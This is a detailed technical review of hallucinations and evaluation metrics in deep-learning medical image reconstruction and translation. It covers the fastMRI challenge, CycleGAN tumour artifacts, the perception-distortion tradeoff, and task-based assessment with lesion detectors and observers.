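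However, the same team usually led on both measures, so the 18 cases are not independent tests. They are good evidence that AIRS Medical had the best network, but weaker evidence that SSIM scores would identify the right image among networks of more equal quality. The radiologists also saw only submissions selected by SSIM score, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred one that was excluded. All five finalist teams had trained their networks to increase SSIM or a variant of it, and some participants felt that this encouraged smoothing rather than what radiologists need.

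The radiologists did not always agree. Muckley and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, which is 0 when there is no agreement on the ranking and 1 when all the rankings are identical. Averaged over the cases, W was 0.457 at fourfold acceleration, 0.386 at eightfold and 0.781 in the Transfer track. With six radiologists, these values correspond to average correlations of roughly 0.35, 0.26 and 0.74 between two radiologists' rankings.

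Muckley and colleagues attribute the low values of W mainly to the near-tie between ATB and Neurospin. That cannot be the whole explanation, because W would have been 0.75 if all six radiologists had put AIRS Medical first and split evenly over the other two. In at least some cases, the radiologists must also have disagreed about first place. Muckley and colleagues also report that agreement generally improved as SSIM scores moved further apart. The Transfer track fits this pattern, but the eightfold track does not. Its gap between first and second place was twice as wide as the fourfold track's, yet agreement was lower.

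SSIM was a much poorer guide to whether an image was good enough to use. At fourfold acceleration, AIRS Medical averaged 0.930 on FLAIR scans, a type of brain scan in which normal fluid looks dark, and the organisers found few artifacts in the FLAIR images they inspected from all three finalists. At eightfold, the same team averaged a higher score, 0.963, on scans made after an injection of contrast agent, yet all three finalists had visibly oversmoothed those images. Several radiologists said that none of the eightfold or Transfer images would be acceptable in practice.

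Radiologists were more favourable about the images at fourfold acceleration, and some could see no major difference between the finalists in how they showed the pathology. Facebook AI's *FastMRI breakthrough shows AI-accelerated MRIs interchangeable with traditional MRIs* (2020) announced a separate clinical study in which radiologists found images made from about a quarter of the usual data diagnostically interchangeable with ordinary scans. That study used knee scans and tested the organisers' own network instead of the challenge entries.

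### The false structures

Muckley and colleagues publish one example of a hallucination from each track. In the fourfold example, Neurospin's network produced a blood vessel absent from the full scan. The patient had surgical staples, and metal distorts the magnetic field, leaving dark patches called susceptibility artifacts. The organisers think these may have caused the false vessel. In another illustration, possibly of the same patient, both Neurospin and ATB exaggerated such a patch and added a few false vessels between it and the wall of a nearby ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities.

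In the eightfold example, ATB's network added a bright line that looks like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. It also blurred the edge of a real mass just outside the brain tissue. In the Transfer example, ResoNNance's network added either a false sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or a false prominent vessel.

Some networks made the opposite error and turned an abnormality into something more normal, such as a sulcus or a vessel. This is arguably more dangerous than erasing the abnormality, because a radiologist who notices an odd blank area may look again but has no reason to recheck an ordinary-looking sulcus. Xia and colleagues recommend a narrow definition of hallucination that counts only false abnormalities. Neither this error nor an ordinary-looking false vessel would clearly qualify under that definition.

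*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Brain Reconstruction Challenge*, a conference abstract by the organisers Riemenschneider, Muckley and colleagues, traces the false vessels to aliasing. Undersampling copies a dark patch left by metal to elsewhere in the image, and the network fails to remove the copy completely. Muckley and colleagues believe that in at least one case an early part of the network created an artifact and later parts reshaped it into something like normal anatomy. The sampling pattern may also have contributed, because the nearly equal intervals between lines in the brain challenge produce distinct copies, whereas the random choice of lines in the knee challenge spreads aliasing out like noise.

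One finalist, MRRecon, had tried to guard against hallucinations. Its network ended with a step that forces the image to agree with the recorded data (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020, *State-of-the-Art Machine Learning MRI Reconstruction in 2020*, an earlier version of the challenge paper). This step cannot correct an extrinsic hallucination, which already agrees with the data. None of the published examples of hallucinations came from MRRecon.

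The frequency of these false structures is unknown. Riemenschneider and colleagues report that anatomy-like hallucinations appeared "to a small degree in all tracks". The radiologists rated artifacts, sharpness and contrast but had no scale for hallucinations, so they could mention false structures only in their comments. Averaging their scores also obscured individual failures. Riemenschneider and colleagues describe one eightfold reconstruction, probably the one with the false cleft, as too badly affected to use, yet ATB's mean artifact score in that track was 1.92, well below the level that would affect diagnosis.

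### What later papers claim

Later papers cite the 2020 challenge for its hallucinations, which Iagaru and colleagues note occurred even among the highest-ranked submissions. In the challenge paper, Muckley and colleagues show examples of false structures from three of the five finalist teams and state that "these images had high SSIM scores". An image with a high SSIM can therefore still contain invented anatomy.

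The paper does not show that SSIM is unrelated to hallucination. Muckley and colleagues did not count false structures in each team's images or compare the SSIM of images with and without them. They name hallucination detection as a gap in their analysis and knew of no automated way to do it at the time. All the published examples come from teams that scored below AIRS Medical, and ResoNNance had the lowest SSIM of any finalist. Hallucinations may have been more common in lower-scoring submissions, but three hand-picked images cannot show whether they were.

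The 2023 review *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction* attributes hallucinations to the three methods that radiologists ranked highest, although no published example comes from the winner. It also says that an SSIM of 95% leaves a "final dissimilar 5%" that could hide disease. It is reasonable to worry about hidden disease, but SSIM does not measure the percentage of the image that is correct. Small differences in texture across the whole brain can lower it to 0.95 with no structure missing. A missing lesion can lower it by a few thousandths or less, so the gap between the score and 1 does not limit how much disease an image might conceal.

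Iagaru and colleagues have since looked for automatic warnings of hallucinations in the fastMRI data. They searched the single-coil scans for pairs of images with closely matching measurements, where a network is at risk of hallucinating. Even the closest pairs did not meet the researchers' condition for a match, and the researchers conclude that searching this collection cannot anticipate or detect hallucinations.

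### Noise in the air around the head

The empty air around the patient affected SSIM more than anything else in the challenges. In 2020 a team called HungryGrads set this background to nearly zero, which is how air should look on an MRI scan. The team's mean SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.5, and Muckley and colleagues estimate that the dark background alone lowered it by about 0.3.

The air in the reference images was grey because of how the organisers combined the scanner's coils. At each pixel they squared the signal from every coil, added the squares and took the square root:

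$$x_{\mathrm{RSS}}=\sqrt{\sum_q |x_q|^2}$$

Here x_q is the image from coil q. Hammernik, Schlemper and colleagues (2019) explain the drawback in *Σ-net*, a longer paper on the holykspace system. Noise can be positive or negative, but its square is always positive, so noise from different coils adds up instead of cancelling and leaves a grey haze wherever the true signal is weak. The organisers knew this but chose the method because it does not favour any one way of estimating the coils' sensitivity.

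The SSIM formula makes a black background expensive. In a window where the output is exactly zero, the fraction for brightness becomes

$$\frac{c_1}{c_1+\mu^2}$$

where μ is the average brightness of the haze. Knoll and colleagues set c₁ to (0.01L)², with L the maximum brightness of the scan. If the haze averages 2% of L, the fraction is 0.2, so the window scores at most 0.2 even though the difference would be hard to see. If such windows cover three eighths of the picture and would otherwise have scored close to 1, the mean SSIM falls by 0.3. These figures are only an illustration, but the loss is of the size that the organisers saw. It is also about a hundred times the 0.003 that a false structure 12 pixels square cost in the earlier example.

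A uniform grey of the right brightness, by contrast, scores nearly full marks, because the haze varies little compared with the constant in the other fraction. Teams therefore had a reason to reproduce the noise, and holykspace, the team of Schlemper and colleagues, did so in 2019. Its main networks combined the coils' signals using maps of each coil's sensitivity, which gives cleaner images than the organisers' method. The team then trained an extra network, optimised for SSIM, to make these clean images look like the noisy reference images. They built it only for the challenge and wrote that it has "no practical relevance" and visibly lowers the quality of their images.

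They faced a similar choice over sharpness. One version of their network, which they adjusted to each patient's k-space data, gave the sharpest and most textured images, and they thought it would look best to the human eye. Its SSIM at fourfold acceleration was 0.909, compared with 0.921 for the average of several networks. They submitted the average, which tied for the worst sharpness score from the radiologists in the fourfold track.

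After the 2020 challenge, Muckley and colleagues recalculated SSIM with most of the background (the air around the head) masked out. HungryGrads improved markedly but still would not have reached any final. The finalists in the fourfold and eightfold tracks stayed the same, but ATB would have qualified in the Transfer track. The background had therefore affected which teams' brain images the radiologists saw.

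## Image translation that adds and removes tumours: how training for realism produces false content

Developers often train image translation networks, which turn one type of scan into another, to produce output that looks like a genuine scan of the new type. The finalists in the 2020 fastMRI challenge instead trained their networks to match a reference image. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed that a network trained for realism can add a tumour to the image of a healthy brain, or remove one from the image of a brain that has it.

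### Tumours that follow the training set

Their networks translated FLAIR brain images into T1-weighted ones, which show the same anatomy with different contrast. They used simulated scans from BRATS 2013, a public tumour dataset, because it contains both versions of every slice and a viewer can see whether a slice has a tumour. Half of the 1,700 slices did. They built training sets from 1,400 slices and kept the other 300 for testing.

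One of the three networks they compared, CycleGAN, learns from a set of FLAIR images and a separate set of T1 images, which need not come from the same patients. A translator f turns a FLAIR image a into a T1 image, and a second translator g turns it back. A discriminator D estimates how likely an image is to be a real T1 scan. Training adjusts f to make this sum small:

$$-\log D(f(a)) + |g(f(a)) - a|$$

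The logarithm term shrinks as the discriminator rates the output more likely to be real. The other term, cycle consistency, shrinks as the return translation gets closer to the original FLAIR image.

CondGAN and the L1 network both learn from matched pairs of FLAIR and T1 images. CondGAN's discriminator receives the FLAIR image together with the T1 image. The L1 network has no discriminator and minimises the absolute difference between its output and the true T1 image, averaged over all pixels.

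Cohen, Luck and Honari trained each network 11 times, raising the share of tumour slices in the T1 training set from 0% to 100%. The paired networks had the same share in their FLAIR training set, while CycleGAN's FLAIR set always had tumours in half its slices. A small classifier network, rather than a doctor, labelled each translated test image as healthy or tumorous, and was right for 80% of the test set.

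The more tumours CycleGAN's T1 training images contained, the more often the classifier detected one in its translations of the same test slices. CycleGAN removed tumours from sick brains when trained only on healthy T1 images, and added them to healthy brains when trained only on tumour images. Cycle consistency did not prevent this, because a translated image can carry the information needed to reconstruct the original without showing it as a visible tumour.

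The classifier's labels changed less for CondGAN, but CondGAN's pixel error varied with the share of tumours in the training set. The labels also did not reflect the full effect, since in some slices that the classifier labelled correctly for all 33 networks, the tumour faded or grew with that share, mainly in the two GANs.

The L1 network changed least. It failed clearly only when it had trained only on tumour-free images and then had to translate an image with a tumour. Its success in the other cases shows that the FLAIR images contained enough information to place the tumours, so CycleGAN's false tumours came from its training.

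Cohen, Luck and Honari call their example a caricature, and few developers would train on healthy T1 scans alone while translating scans of tumour patients. But a milder imbalance could easily arise by accident if a hospital's two collections of scans came from different groups of patients. The researchers trained only one network for each setting, so their results don't show how much the outcome would vary between runs. They advise against using translated images for diagnosis without tools to verify them, but don't object to using the images to train other programs.

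FID could reward this fault because a network that erases every tumour matches a tumour-free comparison set better than one that keeps them. PSNR and SSIM would fall somewhat if a tumour were missing, but they require matched image pairs, and developers often choose CycleGAN because they lack such pairs.

### Later studies: realistic images and missed lesions

CycleGAN is still used. Du, Cozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning brain tumor imaging*, used it to make maps of fractional anisotropy (FA) from T1 scans. FA measures how strongly water in tissue moves along one direction, which helps surgeons see where nerve fibres run near a tumour. A real FA map requires an additional diffusion scan. A T1 scan does not record the direction of water movement, so the network has to infer it from anatomy.

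The maps of 56 test patients with tumours had a mean SSIM of about 0.88. Two radiologists then used a program described as a tool for evaluating hallucinations. It displayed a T1 scan and an FA map, and they judged whether the map was real or synthetic. After 60 scans, one had been right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Du and colleagues concluded that the quality was satisfactory.

This test measures how realistic a synthetic map looks, so a map with a convincing but false fibre tract would pass, and an accurate but slightly blurred one might fail. To check for false features, the radiologists would have had to compare each synthetic map with the same patient's real map, which the dataset included.

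Du and colleagues used a computer to compare the real and synthetic maps inside the tumours. They marked every point where FA exceeded a threshold in each map, then measured the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.05, which includes nearly all tissue, the overlap was 0.97. At thresholds above 0.25, it fell below 0.50. The synthetic maps thus showed that tissue was present but were poor at locating the remaining organised fibres, which a surgeon would want to spare.

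PSNR and SSIM were nevertheless higher inside the tumours than in the rest of the brain. Du and colleagues took this to mean that the network captured tumours especially well. A simpler explanation is that FA is low in most tumour tissue, and two dark, nearly uniform patches score well even if their faint details differ.

*Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* also used the same real-or-synthetic test, on translated scans of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain. Two neuroradiologists were right 49% and 52% of the time. They judged about four fifths of all the images, both real and synthetic, to be real.

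Asking radiologists to find disease is more informative. Zormpas-Petridis, Kalantar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating synthetic CEM from low-energy images using deep learning*, trained a CycleGAN on matched pairs to imitate contrast-enhanced mammograms, in which an injected iodine dye highlights suspicious tissue. Three radiologists looked for lesions in 63 breasts on both real and synthetic contrast images, with at least two weeks between the two readings. The radiologists were told to report any hallucinations and reported none.

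The radiologists also found fewer lesions on the synthetic images. Sensitivity, the share of breasts with lesions that they identified, fell from 87.4% to 72.1%. With 37 affected breasts and three readers, that corresponds to 14 misses on real images and 31 on synthetic ones. Specificity, the share of lesion-free breasts that they correctly cleared, fell only from 92.3% to 90.0%. They reported no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because they could not compare each synthetic image with the real one. None of the synthetic images, however, had the false bright halo near the edge of the breast that appeared in more than half of the real contrast images.

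Heidarikahkesh, Schreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Detect What Is Not Injected?*, ran a similar test on breast MRI, using software instead of radiologists. Their network generated synthetic contrast-enhanced scans from several unenhanced ones. A lesion detector trained on real contrast scans found about 63 of 69 malignant lesions (91%) on real images and about 58 (84%) on synthetic images. Two of the 58 were lesions it had missed on the real images, so it missed about seven on the synthetic images that it had found on the real ones. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. The loss may have been small because the inputs included diffusion scans, which can reveal tumours without contrast dye. The lesions that remained in the synthetic images were dimmer, relative to the rest of the image, than on real scans.

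A single network can both add false structures and miss real ones. In *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI*, a network produced false bright regions in some patients and only partly highlighted the tumours in others. One tumour appeared to have a dead core on the real contrast scan but not on the synthetic one. The core was not clearly visible in the input, so the network had little information with which to reproduce it.

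Some studies found smaller problems. *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images in glioma segmentation* describes subtle changes inside brain tumours despite high PSNR and SSIM, but its authors did not think they would have altered a tumour's grade. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, a systematic review, covers one test of a product that synthesises a type of spine scan. Radiologists rated the synthetic images half a point better on a five-point quality scale, but their agreement with each other fell by 3.23% on whether disease was present and rose by 0.85% on its severity.

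### One uncertain lesion

A balanced training set would correct the fault in the 2018 experiment, but it would not make up for information missing from the scans. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans that look alike, and each patient has a 30% chance of having a lesion of brightness a on a background of zero. About 300 of them have the lesion, and nothing in the data shows which ones.

A program that minimises squared error gives every patient the average of the possible images, with a faint lesion of brightness 0.3a. Its expected squared error is

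$$0.3\,(a-0.3a)^2 + 0.7\,(0.3a)^2 = 0.21a^2$$

No patient looks like this, because the lesion is either fully present or absent. The image falls between the two, so it suggests some disease in 700 healthy people and understates it in 300 sick ones.

A posterior sampler instead picks one of the possible images at random, according to its probability. It shows a full lesion in about 300 patients, chosen regardless of who is ill, so only 90 of them have one. The sampler adds a false lesion in 210 healthy patients and misses a real one in 210 sick patients, each 21% of the total. Each mistake adds an error of a², so the expected error is 0.42a², twice that of the average image. Yet 30% of the outputs show a lesion, so as a set they match the real images exactly.

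A program that chooses the most probable image does not solve the problem either. It never shows the lesion, so it invents none but misses all 300, and its expected error is 0.30a².

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, give a way to put a number on realism. They imagine an ideal judge who sees one image and has to decide whether it is real or the output of a program. If half of the images are real, the judge succeeds with probability

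$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

Here p_X describes how often each image occurs among real ones, and the other p does the same for the program's outputs. The distance d_TV between them is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no image in common. A success rate of 50% therefore means perfect realism.

| Program | What it shows | Full lesions invented | Lesions missed | Squared error | Ideal judge's success |
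|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average image | Faint lesion in everyone | None | None entirely, all understated | 0.21a² | 100% |
| Most probable image | No lesion in anyone | None | 30% of patients | 0.30a² | 65% |
| Posterior sampler | Full lesion in 30% | 21% of patients | 21% of patients | 0.42a² | 50% |

The most realistic program in the table has the largest error and is the only one that creates entire false lesions. The judge cannot detect them because it has no information about which patient each image belongs to. The radiologists who reviewed synthetic FA maps were similarly limited, because they had the T1 scan to help them but not the true map.

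### The tradeoff between accuracy and realism

Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict is general. They call the average difference between output and truth distortion, and define the best realism available at each level of it:

$$P(D)=\min\bigl\{\,d(p_X,p_{\hat X}) \;:\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D\,\bigr\}$$

Here Δ is any measure of the difference between the true image X and the output X̂, and d is a distance between the set of real images and the set of outputs. The minimum is over all programs, including randomised ones, whose average difference is at most D. By the theorem, P(D) never increases as D increases. Wherever the curve slopes, a program on it cannot gain accuracy without losing realism, or the reverse.

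The theorem applies when the measurement does not determine the image. If d is convex, as most common distances are, the curve is also steepest where distortion is lowest, so a small gain in accuracy there brings a large loss of realism. The theorem sets no condition on Δ, so replacing PSNR with SSIM or LPIPS does not remove the conflict, though it may soften it. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. None combined the best accuracy with the best realism on any of six measures of difference, but the conflict tended to be milder for measures that capture the meaning of an image.

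They also showed that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, which corresponds to a loss of about 3 decibels in PSNR. A posterior sampler's error is always exactly twice the minimum. In the lesion example, no perfectly realistic program can have a lower error than that, because the data don't show which patients have lesions.

Usually the data do give some indication of whether a patient has the lesion. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) showed that a sampler is then not the most accurate realistic program. Suppose that half of the patients have a 50% chance of the lesion and the other half a 10% chance. A sampler's error is 0.34a². A program that shows the lesion in 60% of the higher-risk group and in none of the lower-risk group has an error of 0.30a², and 30% of its images still contain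 a lesion. However, this program hides the lesion of every affected patient in the lower-risk group.

For squared error and a distance called Wasserstein-2, Freirich and colleagues found the exact curve:

$$D(P)=D^*+\left(P^*-P\right)^2 \quad\text{for } P\le P^*$$

D* is the minimum error, P* is the distance between the real images and the average images that achieve this minimum, and P is the distance the developer will accept. A program can reach any point on the curve by blending the average image, pixel by pixel, with the output of the most accurate realistic program.

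In the original lesion example, the formula gives an equal blend of the average image and the sampler's output an error of 0.2625a², only 25% above the minimum. The blend's PSNR is therefore less than 1 decibel below that of the average image, even if one scores only the lesion, yet the blend still shows a lesion at 65% of full brightness in the same 210 healthy patients.

Developers can also choose a position between accuracy and realism during training. Blau and Michaeli describe the usual recipe for a GAN that restores images:

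$$\ell = \ell_{\text{distortion}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{adv}}$$

The first part penalises differences from the true image and the second penalises outputs that the discriminator can recognise as generated, so a larger λ favours realism. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) lists adjusting the sampler as another option. None of these settings adds information about the patient. Blau and Michaeli name medical imaging as a field where accuracy may matter more than looks.

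### Realism and uncertainty

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, linked realism to hallucination more directly. (This is a different Cohen from the one who led the tumour experiment.) They start from the inherent uncertainty of a problem, meaning how much remains unknown about the image X after the measurement Y:

$$N(X|Y)=\frac{\exp\bigl(2\,h(X|Y)/d\bigr)}{2\pi e}$$

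Here h is entropy, which measures how widely the possible images spread, and d is the number of pixels. The formula converts entropy into the variance of random noise with the same entropy. They apply it to the program's error, X̂ − X, and ask how small the result can be at each level of realism. The minimum equals the inherent uncertainty if realism does not matter, and rises to at least twice that if realism is perfect.

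Their definition of realism is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's because the outputs must match the real images for each measurement separately, not just over all patients together. The program that showed lesions only in the higher-risk group would fail this test, and only posterior sampling can pass it perfectly. The error doubles because the sampler's random choice adds as much spread to it as the unknown truth does.

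This quantity measures the randomness that a program adds, not the number of false structures, so the paper's reading of it as an amount of hallucination is a stretch. A program that always gives the same output for the same input achieves the minimum, even if that output is blank or contains an invented tumour, because subtracting a fixed image does not change the spread of what is unknown. The quantity is also uninformative about a lesion that is either present or absent, as in the example above, because the formula gives such a case an uncertainty of zero.

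The experiments are consistent with the theory but do not prove it. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues used automatic realism scores to test programs that enlarge photographs fourfold and others that fill in missing regions. No program had both high realism and low uncertainty, and uncertainty rose along with squared error. However, their main results use an upper limit on the uncertainty, which can be high even when the uncertainty itself is low. An appendix adds direct statistical estimates, which they report as further support. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) also point out in *CHEM*, a paper on another hallucination measure, that entropy is hard to estimate for data with as many dimensions as an image.

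### Showing many samples instead of one

Defenders of posterior sampling can reply that the harm comes from showing a single sample. In the lesion example, one sample gives a confident answer that is wrong for 42% of patients. A thousand samples for the same patient would show the lesion about 300 times, which tells the radiologist that its probability is about 30%. Averaging n samples also brings the squared error down to

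$$0.21a^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

so ten samples already come within 10% of the minimum. The average image alone has that accuracy too, but it cannot distinguish a 30% chance of a bright lesion from the certainty of a faint one.

In *Deep Bayesian Inversion*, Adler and Öktem (2018) trained a GAN on CT scans from nine patients, with a simulated radiation dose of 2% of normal. They tested it on a tenth patient, who had a dark spot in the liver that might be a tumour. GANs of this kind tend to ignore their random input and return the same image every time for a given scan, so Adler and Öktem redesigned the discriminator to keep the samples varied.

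They generated 1,000 samples, at 40 seconds per slice, and measured the difference in brightness between the spot and the surrounding liver in each. They counted the spot as present if the difference exceeded 10 Hounsfield units, the standard scale of CT brightness. More than 95% of the samples met this threshold, and the normal-dose scan confirmed that the spot was real. Some samples contained white blobs, but the samples varied widely at those places, which showed that the blobs were doubtful. A doctor who saw only one sample could not have seen this variation.

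This demonstration is useful, but it covers one real spot in one patient, so it does not show how often the method would give a high probability to a spot that does not exist. The calculation also depends on samples that reflect the true probabilities. Iagaru and colleagues warn that the spread of generated images can be miscalibrated, so that a hallucination appears as a high-confidence feature. The tumour experiment shows one way this could happen. A sampler trained only on healthy brains might produce a thousand healthy images for a patient with a tumour, which would make it look certain that the patient had no tumour.

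## Prostate and knee MRI: higher similarity scores and poorer detection of disease

Most software gives the radiologist one image instead of a thousand samples, and someone has to decide whether that image is good enough. In task-based assessment, researchers grade images by how well an observer, either a person or a program, can do a particular job with them, such as finding a tumour. Herman, Roca and colleagues (2022) stress in *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks* that the grade depends on the job, the observer and the set of images, so researchers have to specify all three.

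### Prostate cancer on faster scans

Van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, used a cancer-detecting program as the observer. They collected scans of 1,535 patients with suspected prostate cancer from three Dutch hospitals. Radiologists had outlined lesions they considered likely to be significant cancers in 733 of these patients.

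The researchers used only T2-weighted scans, which show anatomy. They converted the finished images back to k-space and deleted data to simulate fourfold and eightfold acceleration. They then restored the images with a U-Net, a common image-processing network, which they had trained to increase SSIM. A separate network, trained only on full scans, marked likely cancers in the images of 306 test patients.

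Because a patient can have several lesions and the detector can raise several false alarms, Van Lohuizen and colleagues plotted the share of lesions found against the number of false alarms per patient. They then took the area under the curve between 0.1 and 2.5 false alarms. The last column shows this area divided by 2.4, the largest possible area on a linear axis, which gives the average share of lesions found over this range.

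| Image | SSIM | Detection area | Average share of lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 1 | 1.58 | 66% |
| Fourfold, restored by the network | 0.78 | 1.33 | 55% |
| Fourfold, not restored | 0.68 | 1.29 | 54% |
| Eightfold, restored by the network | 0.67 | 1.12 | 47% |
| Eightfold, not restored | 0.51 | 0.95 | 40% |

SSIM and the detector rank the five kinds of image in the same order, but the sizes of the differences don't match. At fourfold acceleration, the network raised SSIM by 0.10 but the detection area by only 0.04, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The restored eightfold images and the unrestored fourfold images have almost the same SSIM, yet their detection areas differ by 0.17.

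Undersampling caused the loss in detection, and the network did not add to it. The network improved the images' appearance much more than it improved the detector's performance. Someone who looked only at the rise in SSIM could conclude that fourfold undersampled scans were nearly ready to replace full ones.

Per patient, the detector's sensitivity was 84% on both the full scans and the restored fourfold images, but its specificity fell from 75% to 54%. Out of 100 patients without a suspicious lesion, it would wrongly flag 46 instead of 25. A different threshold would prevent some false alarms but miss more lesions, and it would not recover the whole loss. The AUC, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen patient with a lesion a higher score than one without, fell from 0.87 to 0.78.

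In one restored image, a faint break in brightness appeared in the outer part of the prostate, and the detector marked a lesion there that it had not marked on the full scan. In another patient, it missed a lesion it had found on the full scan. Van Lohuizen and colleagues call both hallucinations, but a change in the detector's output does not prove that a radiologist would make the same mistake.

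### A detector in place of a radiologist

To check the detector, a radiologist with more than eight years of experience compared full and accelerated images from the 15 patients for whom the detector's output changed most and the 15 for whom it changed least. Agreement between the radiologist and the detector, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.2 at fourfold acceleration and 0.4 at eightfold.

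This is weak support. The confidence interval at fourfold ran from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the agreement may have been no better than chance, even though the researchers had picked cases from the two extremes. But the radiologist compared pairs of images side by side, while the detector searched each image separately for cancer, which might explain some of the disagreement.

An automatic observer saves time. Van Lohuizen and colleagues used one to process 918 scans in less than 30 minutes and estimate that a radiologist would need two to three weeks. It also gives the same answer every time it reads the same scan, and it searches the whole prostate, so it can respond to an invented lesion as well as a missing one.

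The main objection is that the detector had never processed a restored image before the test. It could perform worse because restored images lack information or because they differ from the images it was trained on. The researchers chose not to retrain it, arguing that radiologists don't retrain for each new technique and that a retrained detector might learn to treat hallucinations as normal. That is reasonable, but it doesn't separate the two causes. A second detector, trained on restored images, would help to do so. If it found as many lesions in restored images as the first finds in full scans, the restored images must still contain the information needed to detect them.

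The detector also did not use diffusion scans, which radiologists rely on most for lesions in the outer prostate, and the researchers had no raw data from the scanners' separate coils. The study is good evidence that acceleration made this program worse at finding cancer, but much weaker evidence about how many cancers a radiologist would miss.

### Meniscal damage in the knee

*Improving radiologist detection of meniscal abnormality* (Konovalova, Tolpadi and colleagues, 2025) compared many more reconstructions. The researchers started with knee scans of 896 people, 406 of them with at least one meniscal abnormality, and trained a detector on the original images. They then tested it on 90 of these people, using 14 sets of images that different networks had reconstructed from eightfold undersampled data. The networks came in two designs, and they had been trained with different error measures.

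The detector's mean average precision, which rises when it finds lesions and falls when it raises false alarms, was 63% on the original images and between 46% and 62% on the 14 reconstructed sets. Nine of those sets scored higher than a comparison set made from the full data, which scored 59%. For most of these networks, then, eightfold acceleration lowered the detector's score only slightly.

SSIM correlated moderately well with detection across the 14 sets, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between SSIM and mean average precision. The correlation rose to 0.81 when Konovalova and colleagues calculated SSIM only inside the boxes the detector drew. For the F1 score, another summary of detection, the correlation was 0.38, which was not statistically significant, and rose to 0.65 inside the boxes.

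Much of the disagreement comes from one network. A U-Net trained only to increase SSIM had the third-highest SSIM of the 14 but the third-lowest mean average precision. Without it, the published values give a correlation of 0.81 for whole-image SSIM too. Training seems to have raised this network's SSIM without improving what SSIM is meant to measure. But the other design, trained the same way, had the highest mean average precision of all, so training for SSIM does not always harm detection.

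SSIM was more useful for rejecting the worst networks than for choosing among the better ones. Detection performance varied by only about two percentage points across the nine best sets, while their SSIM ranged from 0.72 to 0.82. Konovalova and colleagues also found no consistent link between a slice's SSIM and whether the detector was right. In 8 of the 14 sets, slices with false alarms had a higher average PSNR than slices with correct detections or misses.

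Calculating SSIM inside the detector's boxes also has a drawback, because the score omits any lesion that a network erases so completely that the detector draws no box around it.

Two radiologists then read 50 knees from the reconstructed set with the highest SSIM. They judged six parts of the meniscus in each knee, and their readings of the original images served as the reference. On the reconstructed images, they missed 15 of 66 abnormal parts and marked 27 of 234 normal parts as abnormal. Not all of these errors came from the reconstruction, since the two radiologists agreed with each other only slightly better on the original images (kappa 0.41) than on the reconstructed ones (0.39). When they could see the detector's boxes, they missed 13 abnormal parts and wrongly marked 22 normal ones.

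### People as observers

Herman and colleagues used a simpler task to measure human performance more precisely. They added a small blurred disk to the centre of some brain images, then showed people pairs of images and asked which one contained the disk. Only one image in each pair did, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Four people, none of them radiologists, each judged 200 pairs for every setting.

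The researchers kept the centre of k-space and deleted some of the remaining lines before a U-Net reconstructed the image.

| Lines kept outside the centre | SSIM | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 94.5% |
| Every second | 0.901 | 92.8% |
| Every third | 0.910 | 79.9% |
| Every fourth | 0.825 | 77.6% |
| Every fifth | 0.805 | 67.6% |

Measuring every third line instead of every second raised SSIM slightly but nearly tripled the share of wrong choices, from 7% to 20%. SSIM fell sharply only when the scan went from every third line to every fourth, which hardly changed how often people chose wrongly. Anyone who used SSIM to decide how far to speed up the scan would therefore stop one step too late for this task. Herman and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the network to increase SSIM rather than to reduce squared error.

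They also warn against judging from a few sample images. In their published examples, keeping every third line looked acceptable even to someone searching for the disk. The loss became clear only over hundreds of pairs with different backgrounds.

### Model observers and the trouble with denoising

A model observer is a program that performs a specific detection task in place of a person. Many are much simpler than the prostate detector. The Hotelling observer, for example, builds the best possible linear test from the average difference between images with and without a lesion and the normal variation among images. A channelized version first reduces each image to a few measures of detail at different scales, which can make its performance similar to a person's.

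*Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods* (Yu, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) used a channelized observer to test denoising of SPECT heart scans, which map blood flow in the heart muscle with a radioactive tracer. A smaller dose of tracer means less radiation for the patient but a noisier image. The researchers simulated 4,800 patients, half with an area of reduced blood flow, and trained networks to estimate normal-dose images from scans at 5% to 20% of the normal dose.

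Denoising significantly improved SSIM and pixel error at every dose and for all four types of defect, but it did not significantly change the observer's AUC for any of them. In Yu and colleagues' examples, the network removed real defects that were still visible in the noisy images and created false ones in healthy hearts.

Their analysis explains how an image can become cleaner without becoming more useful. The observer's ability to separate the two groups of patients depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

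$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\Delta\bar v^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}\Delta\bar v$$

Here Δv̄ is the average difference in the observer's measures between patients with and without a defect, and K describes how much those measures vary within each group. With a single measure, the ratio is the difference divided by the standard deviation. Suppose both are 10, so the ratio is 1. If denoising halves the standard deviation to 5 but cuts the difference to 4, the image looks much smoother, but the ratio falls to 0.8. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in their actual scans, where the networks reduced the contrast of the defects by more than they reduced the noise.

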